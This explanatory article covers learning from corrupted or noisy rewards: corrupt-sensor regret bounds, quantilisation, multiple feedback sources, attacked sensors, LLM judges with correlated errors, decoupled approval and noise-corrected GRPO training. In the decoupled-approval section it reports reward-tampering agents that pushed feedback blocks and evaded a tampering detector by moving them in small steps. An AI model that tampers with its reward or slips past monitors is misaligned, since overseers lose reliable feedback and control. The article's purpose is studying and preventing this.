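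Suppose there are ten risky rooms, with readings of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The learner visits them all and settles in the one with the highest expected true reward, say the room with a reading of 1. The same readings would occur in a world where that room is truly worth 0.1, the room with a reading of 0.1 is truly worth 1, and the other eight sensors are accurate. Only two sensors are corrupt in this world, and high rewards are as common as before. The learner behaves the same way there, so it stays in a room worth 0.1 and gets 0.9 less at every step than it would in the best room.

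Distrusting the highest reading doesn't solve the problem. If the learner prefers the room that reads 0.9, the proof constructs a case where that room is worth 0.1, but if it prefers the room that reads 0.1, that reading may be accurate. With 1,000 rooms, the same construction gives a worst-case regret of 0.999, although only 0.2% of the rooms are corrupt. The learner can't check a reading against any other view of the room, because each reading comes from inside the room it describes.

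This example requires two corrupt rooms. The environment guarantees that at least one room is worth 1. If only one sensor could be corrupt, the reading of 1 would have to be correct, because otherwise no room would be worth 1.

The theorem also requires that, for some set of readings, the prior makes one room strictly better in expectation than all the others. Nearly all priors do this, though some highly uniform ones don't. The learner must also give the harmful world a nonzero probability, but it can be very small. If the learner correctly assigns a probability of one in a thousand, that world adds only 0.0009 to its average loss per step. The theorem is therefore about worst cases and does not show that Bayesian learners usually do badly.

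The worst case is still relevant, because a learner that seeks high readings also seeks out sensors that read too high. In Everitt and colleagues' shower and boat race examples, the learner prefers the corrupt states. If faults tend to inflate readings, a prior that treats corruption as equally likely in every state would underestimate this danger.

### Limiting regret without identifying the reward

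*Quantilisation*, which Everitt and colleagues take from Taylor (2016), limits this danger by making the learner less selective. A quantilising learner visits every state, picks one at random from those with readings of at least δ, and stays there, rather than going to the state with the highest reading.

Take 2,000 risky rooms in the same kind of easy environment, with at most two corrupt, or 0.1%. Everitt and colleagues' formula sets the threshold at

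δ = 1 − √(share of corrupt states) = 1 − √0.001 ≈ 0.968.

At least 63 rooms pass this threshold, so the learner's chance of picking a corrupt one is at most about 3.2%. An honest room that passes is worth at least 0.968. The learner's expected reward is therefore at least 0.968 × 0.968 ≈ 0.94, and its regret is at most about 0.06 per step. In the construction behind Theorem 16, the Bayesian learner's worst-case regret with 2,000 rooms is 0.9995.

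The quantilising learner never finds out which rooms are corrupt, and is protected only because they are a small part of the set it chooses from. Raising the threshold would increase the reward from an uncorrupted room but also the chance of picking a corrupt one, and the formula for δ balances the two. This protection slightly reduces the learner's reward even when every sensor is accurate. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average room above the threshold is worth about 0.984, so the learner loses about 0.016 per step.

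The guarantee gets weaker quickly as corruption becomes more common:

| Share of corrupt states | Threshold δ | Upper limit on regret per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.968 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.684 | 0.53 |

The result also depends on what the learner randomises over. Suppose 100 doors lead to just two rooms. One door leads to an uncorrupted room worth 0.99, and the other 99 lead to a corrupt room that reads 1 but is worth 0. A learner that occasionally picks a random door will almost always end up in the corrupt room. A quantilising learner picks randomly between the two rooms instead, so it has an even chance of choosing the uncorrupted one.

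If no single state gives a high reward for long, the learner must choose among policies. Picking at random from the policies with the highest observed reward can fail, because many of them may get that reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues' general version requires the policies to get their rewards from separate sets of states and favours policies supported by more states. They describe it as a theoretical construction because it requires estimating the value of every policy that chooses actions based on the current state.

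The guarantee also depends on counting corrupt states correctly. If one wiring fault inflates the readings in 200 of the 2,000 rooms, 10% of the states are corrupt, and the limit on regret rises from 0.06 to 0.53 even with the threshold adjusted to match.

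## When can several feedback sources recover what one cannot?

Quantilisation limits the damage from false readings, but a learner usually needs another source of feedback to find out which readings are false. In the simplest case, the learner has two sources and knows how each one distorts the reward. Each source may give the same signal for several rewards, but together they identify the reward if no two possible rewards produce the same pair of signals.

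Suppose gauge A reports every reward above 1 as 1, and gauge B reports every reward below 1 as 1.

| True reward | Gauge A | Gauge B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 7 |

The two readings always add up to the true reward plus 1, so the learner can recover the reward by adding them and subtracting 1. This also works for averages, so the learner doesn't have to read both gauges on the same step. For example, the option that gives 10 half the time and 0 otherwise averages 0.5 on gauge A and 5.5 on gauge B, and 0.5 + 5.5 − 1 gives the correct average of 5.

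Other pairs of gauges need to be read at the same time. Suppose one gauge shows a reward's size without its sign, and the other shows only the sign. An option that gives 3 or −1 with equal probability has an average size of 2 and is positive half the time. The same is true of an option that gives 1 or −3. But the first option is worth 1 on average and the second −1. A learner that has only separate logs of the two gauges can't tell these options apart, but one that reads both gauges at each step can multiply size by sign to recover each reward.

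When two feedback sources have linear distortions, the remaining ambiguity is whatever lies in both kernels. The cleaning robot's shift totals left the rewards of the hall, kitchen and bathroom at (2 + t, 3 − t, 1 + t). A score of 6 for the whole house gives 6 + t = 6, so t = 0 and the rewards are identified. A score for the hall minus the bathroom would add nothing, because it equals the morning total minus the evening total, which is 1 for every t.

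Skalse and colleagues call two sources *incomparable* if each distinguishes some pair of reward functions that the other does not. Their Theorem 4.1 states that combining incomparable sources leaves less ambiguity than either source alone. This is because if source X can't distinguish R1 from R2 but source Y can, adding Y to X separates them, and the same holds with X and Y swapped. If the sources are comparable, one already makes every distinction that the other makes, so adding the other can only reduce noise.

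Combining feedback sources can reduce ambiguity but still leave too much. The morning and evening totals are incomparable, yet together they left t unknown. Skalse and colleagues also warn that most of the sources they studied have similar ambiguities in a fixed environment. For example, unlimited noisy comparisons of complete trajectories already reveal everything about reachable steps that a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's behaviour would.

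One suggestion is to collect data from several environments instead of one. For the delivery robot's shortcut, data from dry weather show only that 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.6, where x is the reward for getting through and y is the reward for getting stuck. Data from heavy rain add that 0.5x + 0.5y = 0. Both equations hold only if x = 1 and y = −1, which are the true rewards.

### Which data to buy

A designer with a limited budget may have to choose between a few accurate labels and many inaccurate ones. Van Rooyen and Williamson derive two rules for this choice:

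- Their upper bound on regret suggests buying the data with the lowest value of cost × (largest corrected loss)².
- Their lower bound suggests buying the data with the highest value of α / cost, where α is the contraction coefficient.

In either case, the designer buys as much as possible of the best type before moving on to the next.

Suppose careful annotators mislabel 10% of answers and careless ones 30%, whichever label is correct. The values of α are then 0.8 and 0.4, so under the second rule careless labels are the better choice if they cost less than half as much as careful ones. If the original loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, the largest corrected losses are 1.125 for careful labels and 1.75 for careless ones. Under the first rule, careless labels are therefore the better choice only if they cost less than 41% as much.

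Both thresholds can overstate how much careless labels are worth. If half of the answers are good and the designer wants to estimate that share, the amount of data needed is proportional to 1/J². Careless labels are then worth buying only if they cost less than a quarter as much as careful ones. The rules come from bounds, so the ranking and price cutoffs they give are approximate.

They also assume that each type of data could identify the truth by itself, which neither clipping gauge can. Gauge B has the highest possible α, 1, because rewards of 5 and 7 never produce the same reading. The second rule would therefore rate gauge B as highly as an undistorted gauge, although it can't distinguish a reward of 0 from a reward of 1.

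### When up to q sources may be false

Suppose the learner doesn't know each source's distortion, only that at most q sources give false readings. Everitt and colleagues study this case with *decoupled feedback*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a robot learns the reward of a room only while standing in it. With decoupled feedback, it receives a reading of the reward in a randomly chosen room.

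Such readings could come from stories about situations the learner isn't in, or from a supervisor who occasionally evaluates a situation carefully. A learner can also watch a supervisor act, since choosing one action over another suggests that the chosen action leads to better states. Everitt and colleagues consider stories and occasional evaluations the safest of these sources.

They assume that errors depend on where the learner is, not on which room the reading describes. A room is *corrupt* if any reading received there is false. As before, at most q rooms are corrupt, and the designers may know that some rooms are safe.

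The example has two states, here a kitchen and a shower. Each state's reward is either 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. Each pair gives the kitchen's reward first, then the shower's, and # means no reading.

| | Readings in the kitchen | Readings in the shower | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled feedback | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | (0, #) | (#, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |

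With decoupled feedback, the robot can conclude that the true rewards are (0, 1), because any others would require both rooms to be corrupt, and the limit allows only one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it can rule out only (1, 0), because every other possibility requires at most one false reading.

Theorem 19 gives a general condition. Suppose the learner can get from any state to any other. It can find the whole true reward function in finite expected time if, for every state, at least one of the following holds:

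- The learner can observe the state's reward from a safe state.
- It can observe the state's reward from more than 2q states.

The proof has two cases. If a reading comes from a safe state, the learner can trust it. If there are instead more than 2q observers, at most q of them give a false reading, so at least q + 1 give the true one and the majority is right.

The other part shows that the learner will eventually collect all these readings. Let D be a limit on the expected number of steps between any two states, for a learner that takes the best route. By Markov's inequality, the best route takes at most 2D steps at least half the time. A learner that acts at random happens to follow that route for 2D steps with probability 1/|A|^(2D), where |A| is the number of actions. It therefore reaches any given state within an expected 4D|A|^(2D) steps. On each visit it has a 1/|S| chance of receiving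 the reading it needs, where |S| is the number of states. There are |S|² pairs of observer and observed state, so the total expected time is at most

4D |A|^(2D) |S|³.

With ten states, four actions and D = 5, the bound is about 21 billion steps. This is enough to prove that the time is finite, but a learner that explored systematically would need far fewer steps.

Once the learner has the true reward function, it can learn to act well in the usual way. Everitt and colleagues prove that, under the same conditions, the average regret per step of the Bayesian learner from their Theorem 16 approaches zero. In the earlier example with two corrupt rooms out of 1,000, five observers per room would be enough.

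### Why 2q observers are not enough

The two-state example had only two observers and q was 1, so the theorem's condition did not hold. The robot still succeeded because the observers agreed. Any value that more than q observers report must be true, since at least one of them is honest.

If the shower reads 0 from the kitchen and 1 from the shower itself, either room could be the corrupt one. The same tie can occur for any q when up to q of 2q observers may be corrupt, because q may report 0 and the other q may report 1, and either group could be wrong. Repeating the readings won't help, but one more observer would break the tie.

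Everitt and colleagues note that a learner could manage with slightly weaker conditions by identifying corrupt states and excluding them. For example, suppose q is 1 and three other observers show that the shower's reading of the bedroom is false. The shower must then be the only corrupt room, so the kitchen's reading of the shower must be true, which settles the tie. This fails if the corrupt room gives a false reading only of the disputed room.

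Ordinary reinforcement learning fails the condition once q reaches 1, unless every risky state's reward is also visible from a safe state. Each state's reward is observed only from that state, but the condition requires more than two observing states when q is 1. No other state's reading can therefore contradict an inflated reading from a corrupt state.

Decoupled feedback doesn't help if the error comes from the evaluation itself. A supervisor who wrongly believes that standing in the shower is useful will give the shower a high score wherever the robot is, so every observer gives the same false reading. Without a limit on q, a learner can't tell a world with no corrupt states from one where all states are corrupt in a consistent way, by the same argument as in the no-free-lunch theorem.

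### Attacked sensors in control theory

Control engineers found the same threshold when studying attackers who take over sensors. The controller has to determine the physical state of a machine, such as its position and speed, while the attacker can make up to q sensors report anything. The controller is given how the machine moves and what each sensor measures, but not which sensors the attacker controls.

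*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (2012) gives an exact condition for linear systems without noise when an attacker can corrupt up to q sensors. The controller can always recover the state if and only if, for every pair of possible starting states, more than 2q sensors would have different uncorrupted readings at some point. If 2q or fewer sensors would differ for some pair, the attacker can make half of them report as if the system had started in the other state, and the controller cannot tell which state is the true one.

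Suppose a cart on a track has three position sensors and two speedometers. The speedometers give the same readings wherever the cart starts if its speed is the same, so only the position sensors can distinguish one starting point from another. To recover the cart's position, the controller needs more than twice as many position sensors as there are attacked sensors. It can therefore tolerate one attacked sensor but not two, even though it has five sensors in total. With two position sensors and three speedometers, it couldn't tolerate any.

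*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) restates the condition as a requirement that the controller can still determine the state after losing any 2q sensors. If an attacker controls half of the sensors, there are only 2q in total, so removing 2q leaves none. Nobody can therefore guarantee recovery against such an attacker, as *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) and *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) both point out.

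However, the attacked sensors must coordinate to produce a tie. Suppose four sensors can each determine the state alone and an attacker controls two of them. The two honest sensors both give the true state. If the attacked ones give two different false states, only the true state appears twice, so the controller can identify it. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) generalises this idea by computing a candidate state from each of many small groups of sensors and looking for a value that several groups share. This method fails only if the attacker can make enough groups produce the same false state.

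### Three judges with unknown error rates

Mistakes in feedback are often random rather than adversarial. Suppose several judges each grade every answer in a large batch as a pass or a fail. The learner has neither the judges' error rates nor any trusted labels, so it can use only the judges' agreement with one another.

Two judges are not enough to determine how accurate each one is. Suppose half of the answers are good, each judge passes half of them, and the two agree 68% of the time. Both judges might be right 80% of the time, or one might be right 95% of the time and the other 70%, and collecting more answers would not distinguish these cases.

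With a third judge, the learner can work out the error rates if the errors are independent. Let θ be the share of good answers, let pᵢ be judge i's pass rate and let Jᵢ be its signal strength. The covariance of two judges' verdicts is the share of answers that both pass minus the product of their pass rates. Independent errors contribute nothing to it, so it comes entirely from the difference between good and bad answers:

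cov(i, k) = θ(1 − θ) Jᵢ Jₖ.

The three covariances reveal how the judges' signal strengths compare. To separate them from θ, the learner also needs a number that involves all three verdicts at once. It subtracts each judge's pass rate from that judge's verdict (1 or 0), multiplies the three results for each answer and averages over the batch. This gives

θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ) J₁ J₂ J₃.

Suppose 60% of the answers are good and the judges have these error rates:

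| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| False-negative rate | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Pass rate | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

The learner sees only the verdicts, from which it computes covariances of 0.1152 for judges 1 and 2, 0.1152 for judges 1 and 3, and 0.0864 for judges 2 and 3. The three-way average is −0.0138. Squaring that average and dividing by the product of the covariances cancels the signal strengths and leaves (1 − 2θ)²/(θ(1 − θ)) = 1/6, so θ is 0.6 or 0.4. If θ is 0.6, the error rates are those in the table. If θ is 0.4, the judges are wrong more often than right, and both of judge 1's error rates are 0.9.

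These two solutions are the same except that "good" and "bad" are swapped. Statisticians call this *label swapping*. Adding judges cannot resolve it, but the learner can if it has a few trusted labels or knows that one judge is right more often than wrong.

Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, derive the general result from a theorem by Joseph Kruskal. Each judge's confusion matrix has a *Kruskal rank*, the largest number I such that any I of its rows are linearly independent. Three judges identify everything up to relabelling if their Kruskal ranks add up to at least 2r + 2, where r is the number of true levels. The result also has these conditions:

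- **The judges' errors are independent given the true level.** Knowing that one judge wrongly passed a bad answer must not make it more likely that another did. This fails if some answers are harder to judge than others, even if the judges never communicate.
- **Each judge is informative enough.** With two levels the ranks must add up to 6, and no rank can exceed 2, so all three judges need a nonzero J. A judge with J = 0 has no covariance with the others, which leaves only two useful judges.
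- **Every level occurs in the batch.** If all the answers are good, the verdicts contain no information about false positives.
- **The learner knows the number of levels.** If bad answers come in two kinds, obvious and subtle, a model with one kind of bad answer is wrong.

With three levels, the ranks must add up to at least 8. Two graders with invertible three-level confusion matrices and one pass-or-fail judge are enough if the judge's pass rate is different at each level.

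Three levels require more judges if every judge gives only a pass or a fail. Four judges produce 16 patterns of verdicts and therefore 15 free frequencies, one more than the model's 14 unknowns. Even so, Allman and colleagues cite an example by Leo Goodman in which infinitely many sets of error rates fit the same frequencies. They prove that five judges are enough except for special combinations of error rates, which have zero probability if the rates are drawn from a continuous distribution.

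In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a practical way to estimate judges' error rates. Their method starts with a guess at each answer's quality, such as the majority verdict, and estimates each judge's error rates from those guesses. It then uses the rates to improve the guesses and repeats both steps until the guesses and rates settle.

The result is a set of error rates and the share of answers that are good, but it doesn't show with certainty whether each answer is good. In the example, an answer that all three judges pass has a 99.4% chance of being good, and one that only judge 1 passes has a 33% chance.

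### When judges make the same mistakes

A learner that assumes judges err independently will underestimate their error rates when they share mistakes. Suppose half of the answers are good and each of three judges is wrong 20% of the time. All three are wrong together on a tenth of the answers, chosen regardless of quality, and their errors are independent on the rest. Each pair of judges then agrees 82% of the time, and the calculation above gives each judge an error rate of 9.9% instead of 20%.

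The learner will also trust unanimous verdicts far too much. It expects 0.13% of them to be wrong, but the real figure is 13.8%.

Verdicts from three judges alone can't show whether their errors are independent, because they provide seven free frequencies and the model has seven unknowns. A fourth judge brings the totals to 15 frequencies and nine unknowns, so the learner can check, for example, whether cov(1, 2) × cov(3, 4) equals cov(1, 3) × cov(2, 4), as independence predicts. But all such tests can miss a mistake that the judges share. If all the judges reward a confident tone instead of correctness, and their other errors are independent, the method will accurately measure how well each judge detects a confident tone.

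Testing for this requires correct labels. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language models from seven companies as judges on 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses between two hypotheses, and in RewardBench between two responses. For each question in the first three datasets, Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct.

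To summarise the overlap in the judges' mistakes, Kohli used a formula from survey sampling. If k equally noisy votes have an average pairwise correlation φ, the variance of their average is (1 + (k − 1)φ)/k times that of a single vote. This is the same variance as for

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. On MNLI, φ was 0.391, so nine judges carried 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Five judges already had 1.96. However many judges one added with the same average correlation, the number could not exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

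| | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Predicted majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge did about as well as the panel on MNLI and better elsewhere, although identifying the best judge requires correct labels. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI questions and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Kohli calculates that this figure would have been about 0.02% if the judges' errors had been independent.

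Some of the correlation between judges' errors could come from ambiguous questions. Kohli allowed each judge's error rates to vary with how much people disagreed about a question, but on MNLI this explained only 7% of the gap between predicted and actual accuracy, or 13.5% with finer groups. Difficulty may explain more, because human disagreement is an imperfect measure of what language models find difficult. Whatever its cause, the correlation violates the condition that a learner relying on independence needs.

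Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much. Pairs from the same company had correlations of about 0.44, versus an average of 0.39 for other pairs. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the average correlation to 0.46.

More complex ways of combining the votes didn't help much either. Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7% on MNLI, slightly below a simple majority vote. Its best result was on AlphaNLI, where it closed about a tenth of the gap. Weighting the judges by their accuracy, measured with correct labels, raised the MNLI score by only 0.2 points.

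Newer models have replaced many of these judges, and Kohli notes that future judges may be less correlated. Halving the correlation would raise the effective votes from 2.2 to 3.5. People seem to do better. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, but this estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable, so it would not account for any habits that particular people share.

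A single checker's mistakes on different answers can also be correlated. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to the same question, though the question's difficulty may explain some of it. By Kohli's formula, averaging over those eight answers reduces the noise from these failures only as much as averaging over 1.7 answers with independent failures would.

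### Decoupled approval

An agent's own actions can also create correlated errors. If pressing a button raises every score the agent receives, high scores will coincide with pressing it, and an ordinary learner will press it more often. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, break this link by asking for feedback on one action while the agent takes another.

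In each state, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to score the other, the *query*. The supervisor scores how much they approve of the action with all its later consequences, so the agent only has to choose the action with the highest expected score.

Suppose an agent works half the time and presses a button the other half. Working deserves a score of 1. Pressing the button deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next score that arrives.

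| Average score for | Query is the action taken | Query drawn independently |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 1 | 6 |
| Pressing the button | 10 | 5 |

With independent queries, the button adds 10 half the time, whichever action the query is about. Both averages rise by 5, so working stays ahead by its true margin of 1. The agent learns the differences between the correct scores but not the scores themselves, and the differences are enough to choose well.

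Uesato and colleagues prove this for *policy gradients*, which make each queried action more or less likely in proportion to its score. Let δ(k) be the true approval of query k, c the amount that tampering adds, and π(k) the probability of drawing k. Because c does not depend on k, the average update is

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] E[∇log π(k)].

The last factor is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, so the average update is the same as without tampering. The added noise remains, but it does not bias the update in any direction. Uesato and colleagues also prove that a version of Q-learning finds the correct differences if it adjusts for how often the agent asks about each action.

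The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two movable blocks represents the feedback, so the agent can change the feedback by pushing a block.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
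| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| True rewards that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row suggests that accidental bumps account for a tampering rate of about 6%. Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from switching to approval, because an agent that considers only its next score has no reason to seek out the blocks. Decoupling then removed most or all of the remaining tampering above that 6%. The approval scores came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment did not test whether people could provide such scores. Using a separate detector to penalise tampering failed because the agent learned to move the blocks in small steps that the detector missed.

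The proof requires tampering to add the same amount to every query's score. Uesato and colleagues call an action *self-aggrandising* if it raises the score only for queries about itself. Suppose pressing a button adds 10 only to queries about pressing it, and the agent presses it with probability p. Queries about pressing the button then score 10p on average, compared with 1 for queries about working. Training therefore makes the agent press the button more often if p is above 0.1 and less often if p is below 0.1. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling can still work while such actions are rare, but they haven't proved it.

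Tampering that overwrites scores has a different effect. If the button replaces the next score with 10, the average is 5.5 for working and 5 for pressing the button, so the order is right but the margin is halved. If it replaces all later scores, the agent learns nothing more.

Decoupling also depends on accurate approval, which may be harder to give because the supervisor must judge actions that the agent didn't take. A supervisor who overrates an action will overrate it in every query, whatever the agent is doing. Adding supervisors helps only if they don't all overrate the same action.

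## Does correcting for known errors work when training language models?

When a language model trains on mathematics or code, a single checker usually marks each answer as a pass or a fail. This is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. If the checker's error rates a and b are known, we can train on the corrected reward, but how much difference this makes depends on the training algorithm.

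The most common algorithm is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each question, often 8 or 16, and the checker scores them. GRPO then calculates each answer's *advantage*, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division.

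When the checker with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1 grades a question that the model gets right half the time, good answers score 0.9 on average and bad ones 0.3, so the group averages 0.6. Subtracting that average leaves good answers with +0.3 and bad ones with −0.3, compared with +0.5 and −0.5 if the verdicts were correct. The subtraction removes a and leaves the correct learning signal multiplied by the signal strength J = 0.6. *Noise-corrected GRPO* proves that Dr. GRPO's average update shrinks by exactly this factor if the errors depend only on whether the answer is good. In standard GRPO, the division adds a second factor, which is close to 1 in this example.

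### Learning, drift and deterioration

Rad and colleagues use this result to predict the course of training. Let p be the share of the model's answers to a question that are bad. In their simplest model, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η J p²(1 − p)² / σ,

where η is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the verdicts. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction:

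- If J is above zero, the share of bad answers falls towards zero.
- If J is zero, the average update is zero and the model only drifts.
- If J is below zero, the share of bad answers rises towards one.

They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They flipped the test results at random with fixed probabilities and ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

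| J | False-positive rate a | False-negative rate b | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The last row is the clearest case for using known error rates. Someone who knew that J was −0.1 could flip every verdict and train with J = 0.1 instead.

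In the two rows with J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to their result about the end of training, where the remaining error shrinks like 1/t² if there are no false negatives and like 1/t if there are some. But that result implies that the checker with only false positives should do better, and it did worse.

The start of training offers a better explanation. On a question that the model gets right 12.8% of the time, the checker with only false negatives passes about 4% of answers, and the one with only false positives passes about 74%. Their values of σ are 0.19 and 0.44, so the equation predicts learning 2.3 times as fast with false negatives. The predicted speeds are equal when half of the answers are right, and above that false positives do less harm. False positives therefore do more harm than false negatives on hard questions,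 at least when the errors are random.

Rad and colleagues summarise their theory as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise slows training but doesn't change where it ends, as long as J is positive. They estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed. This estimate counts only the average update, and noise in individual verdicts raises the training needed further, towards the factor of 1/J² derived earlier.

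Their runs stopped after two passes through the problems, so they couldn't show whether the noisy runs would have caught up. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this with two smaller Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, using controlled error rates and varying the number of answers per question. The gap in accuracy persisted with much more computation.

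Other results are more favourable. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, inverted every verdict on 40% of the questions, which gives an average J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on MATH-500, against 76% with correct verdicts. With half of the questions inverted, it failed to learn, as expected when J = 0. But Gupta and Joshi point out that in the same study Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% inverted, although J was 0.4.

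One reason noise can lower the final accuracy is the *KL penalty*, which many developers add to keep the model close to its starting point. Errors reduce the pull of the reward to about J times its original strength but leave the penalty at full strength, so training settles nearer to where it began. For a model that starts at 50% accuracy with a penalty weight of 2, the formula in *Noise-corrected GRPO* gives a final accuracy of 76% with correct verdicts and 66% with the checker above. Rad and colleagues also find that the endpoint depends on J when there is a penalty, and they set the penalty to zero in their experiments.

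### What a correction can change

The corrected reward subtracts a from each verdict and divides the result by J. In standard GRPO, neither step changes the advantages when J is positive. GRPO already subtracts the group average, which removes a, and it divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels J.

In Dr. GRPO, the division by J does not cancel out, and it restores the average update to full strength. The designer could get the same result without the correction by multiplying the step size by 1/J and the weight of the KL penalty by J. With J = 0.6, the step size would be 1.67 times as large and the penalty weight 0.6 times as large. When the error rates are the same for every answer, knowing them helps the designer choose these settings but provides no information about which answers are good.

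*Noise-corrected GRPO* extends the correction to standard GRPO by dividing by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation instead of that of the verdicts. Both versions require a and b.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two corrections. The backward correction is the corrected reward again and requires both rates. The forward correction changes the weight of each answer in the update and requires only b. To see how b can be enough, suppose the learner records b for a pass and b − 1 for a fail. With the checker above, these numbers are 0.1 and −0.9:

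- Good answers average 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.
- Bad answers average 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = −0.6, which is −J.

On average, training then leaves good answers alone and makes bad ones less likely. Because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1, this has the same average effect as giving good answers +0.6 and bad ones 0. Neither number contains a or grows when J is small, so this method avoids the extra noise of the backward correction. Gupta and Joshi note that both corrections must come after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel them.

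*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes the correction of Cai and colleagues as effectively a change in learning rate, which fits the arithmetic for uniform errors. A fair test should therefore compare the correction with uncorrected training at several learning rates and penalty weights, since a gain at one setting could come from the setting rather than the correction.

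### Experiments with corrected rewards

The first experiments of this kind used video games. Wang and colleagues added random errors to the rewards in five Atari games and trained agents with PPO, a standard algorithm. Their surrogate reward raised the average score by about 85% when the error rate was 10% and by about 81% when it was 30%.

A later method, the *distributional reward critic*, doesn't need the confusion matrix. It learns the distribution of observed rewards for each step and takes the most common level as the true one. This works if the correct level appears more often than any other.

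*Noise-corrected GRPO* contains the most detailed tests on language models. The table shows some of its results for Dr. GRPO with random errors at known rates. MATH is a set of competition problems.

| Model and task | a | b | Correct verdicts | Errors, no correction | Errors, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 0.1 | 0.2 | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 0.4 | 0.5 | 74.3% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
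| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 0.1 | 0.2 | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 0.4 | 0.5 | 65.7% | 35.0% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 0.3 | 0.4 | 52.2% | 24.9% | 31.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 0.3 | 0.4 | 52.8% | 52.6% | 53.0% |

The correction helped in all 16 such comparisons, but it usually recovered only part of the loss. When J was 0.1, Qwen3-0.6B regained 8 of the 26 points it had lost. One would expect partial recovery from a method that restores the average update but magnifies the noise.

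Llama-3.2-1B did 5 points better with corrected errors than with correct verdicts. The correction can't supply information that correct verdicts lack, so something else must explain the gain. The paper suggests that the correction also acts as regularisation, which helps the model do better on new problems. Chance is also possible, because Gupta and Joshi list this study among those whose central results rest on a single run or a single pairing of model and judge.

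The tests with standard GRPO give some idea of how large chance differences can be. In place of the checker, these tests used two *reward models*, which are language models trained to score answers.

| Reward model | No correction | Plain correction | Correction with adjusted standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 76.5% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.4% | 73.1% | 75.2% |

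The plain correction cancels in standard GRPO, so the first two columns should differ only by chance. With the first reward model, they differ by 3.7 points (76.5% and 72.8%), which is more than the adjusted method's gain of 2.6 points. The paper presents this drop as evidence that the plain correction is harmful, even though its own theory implies that the two runs were equivalent.

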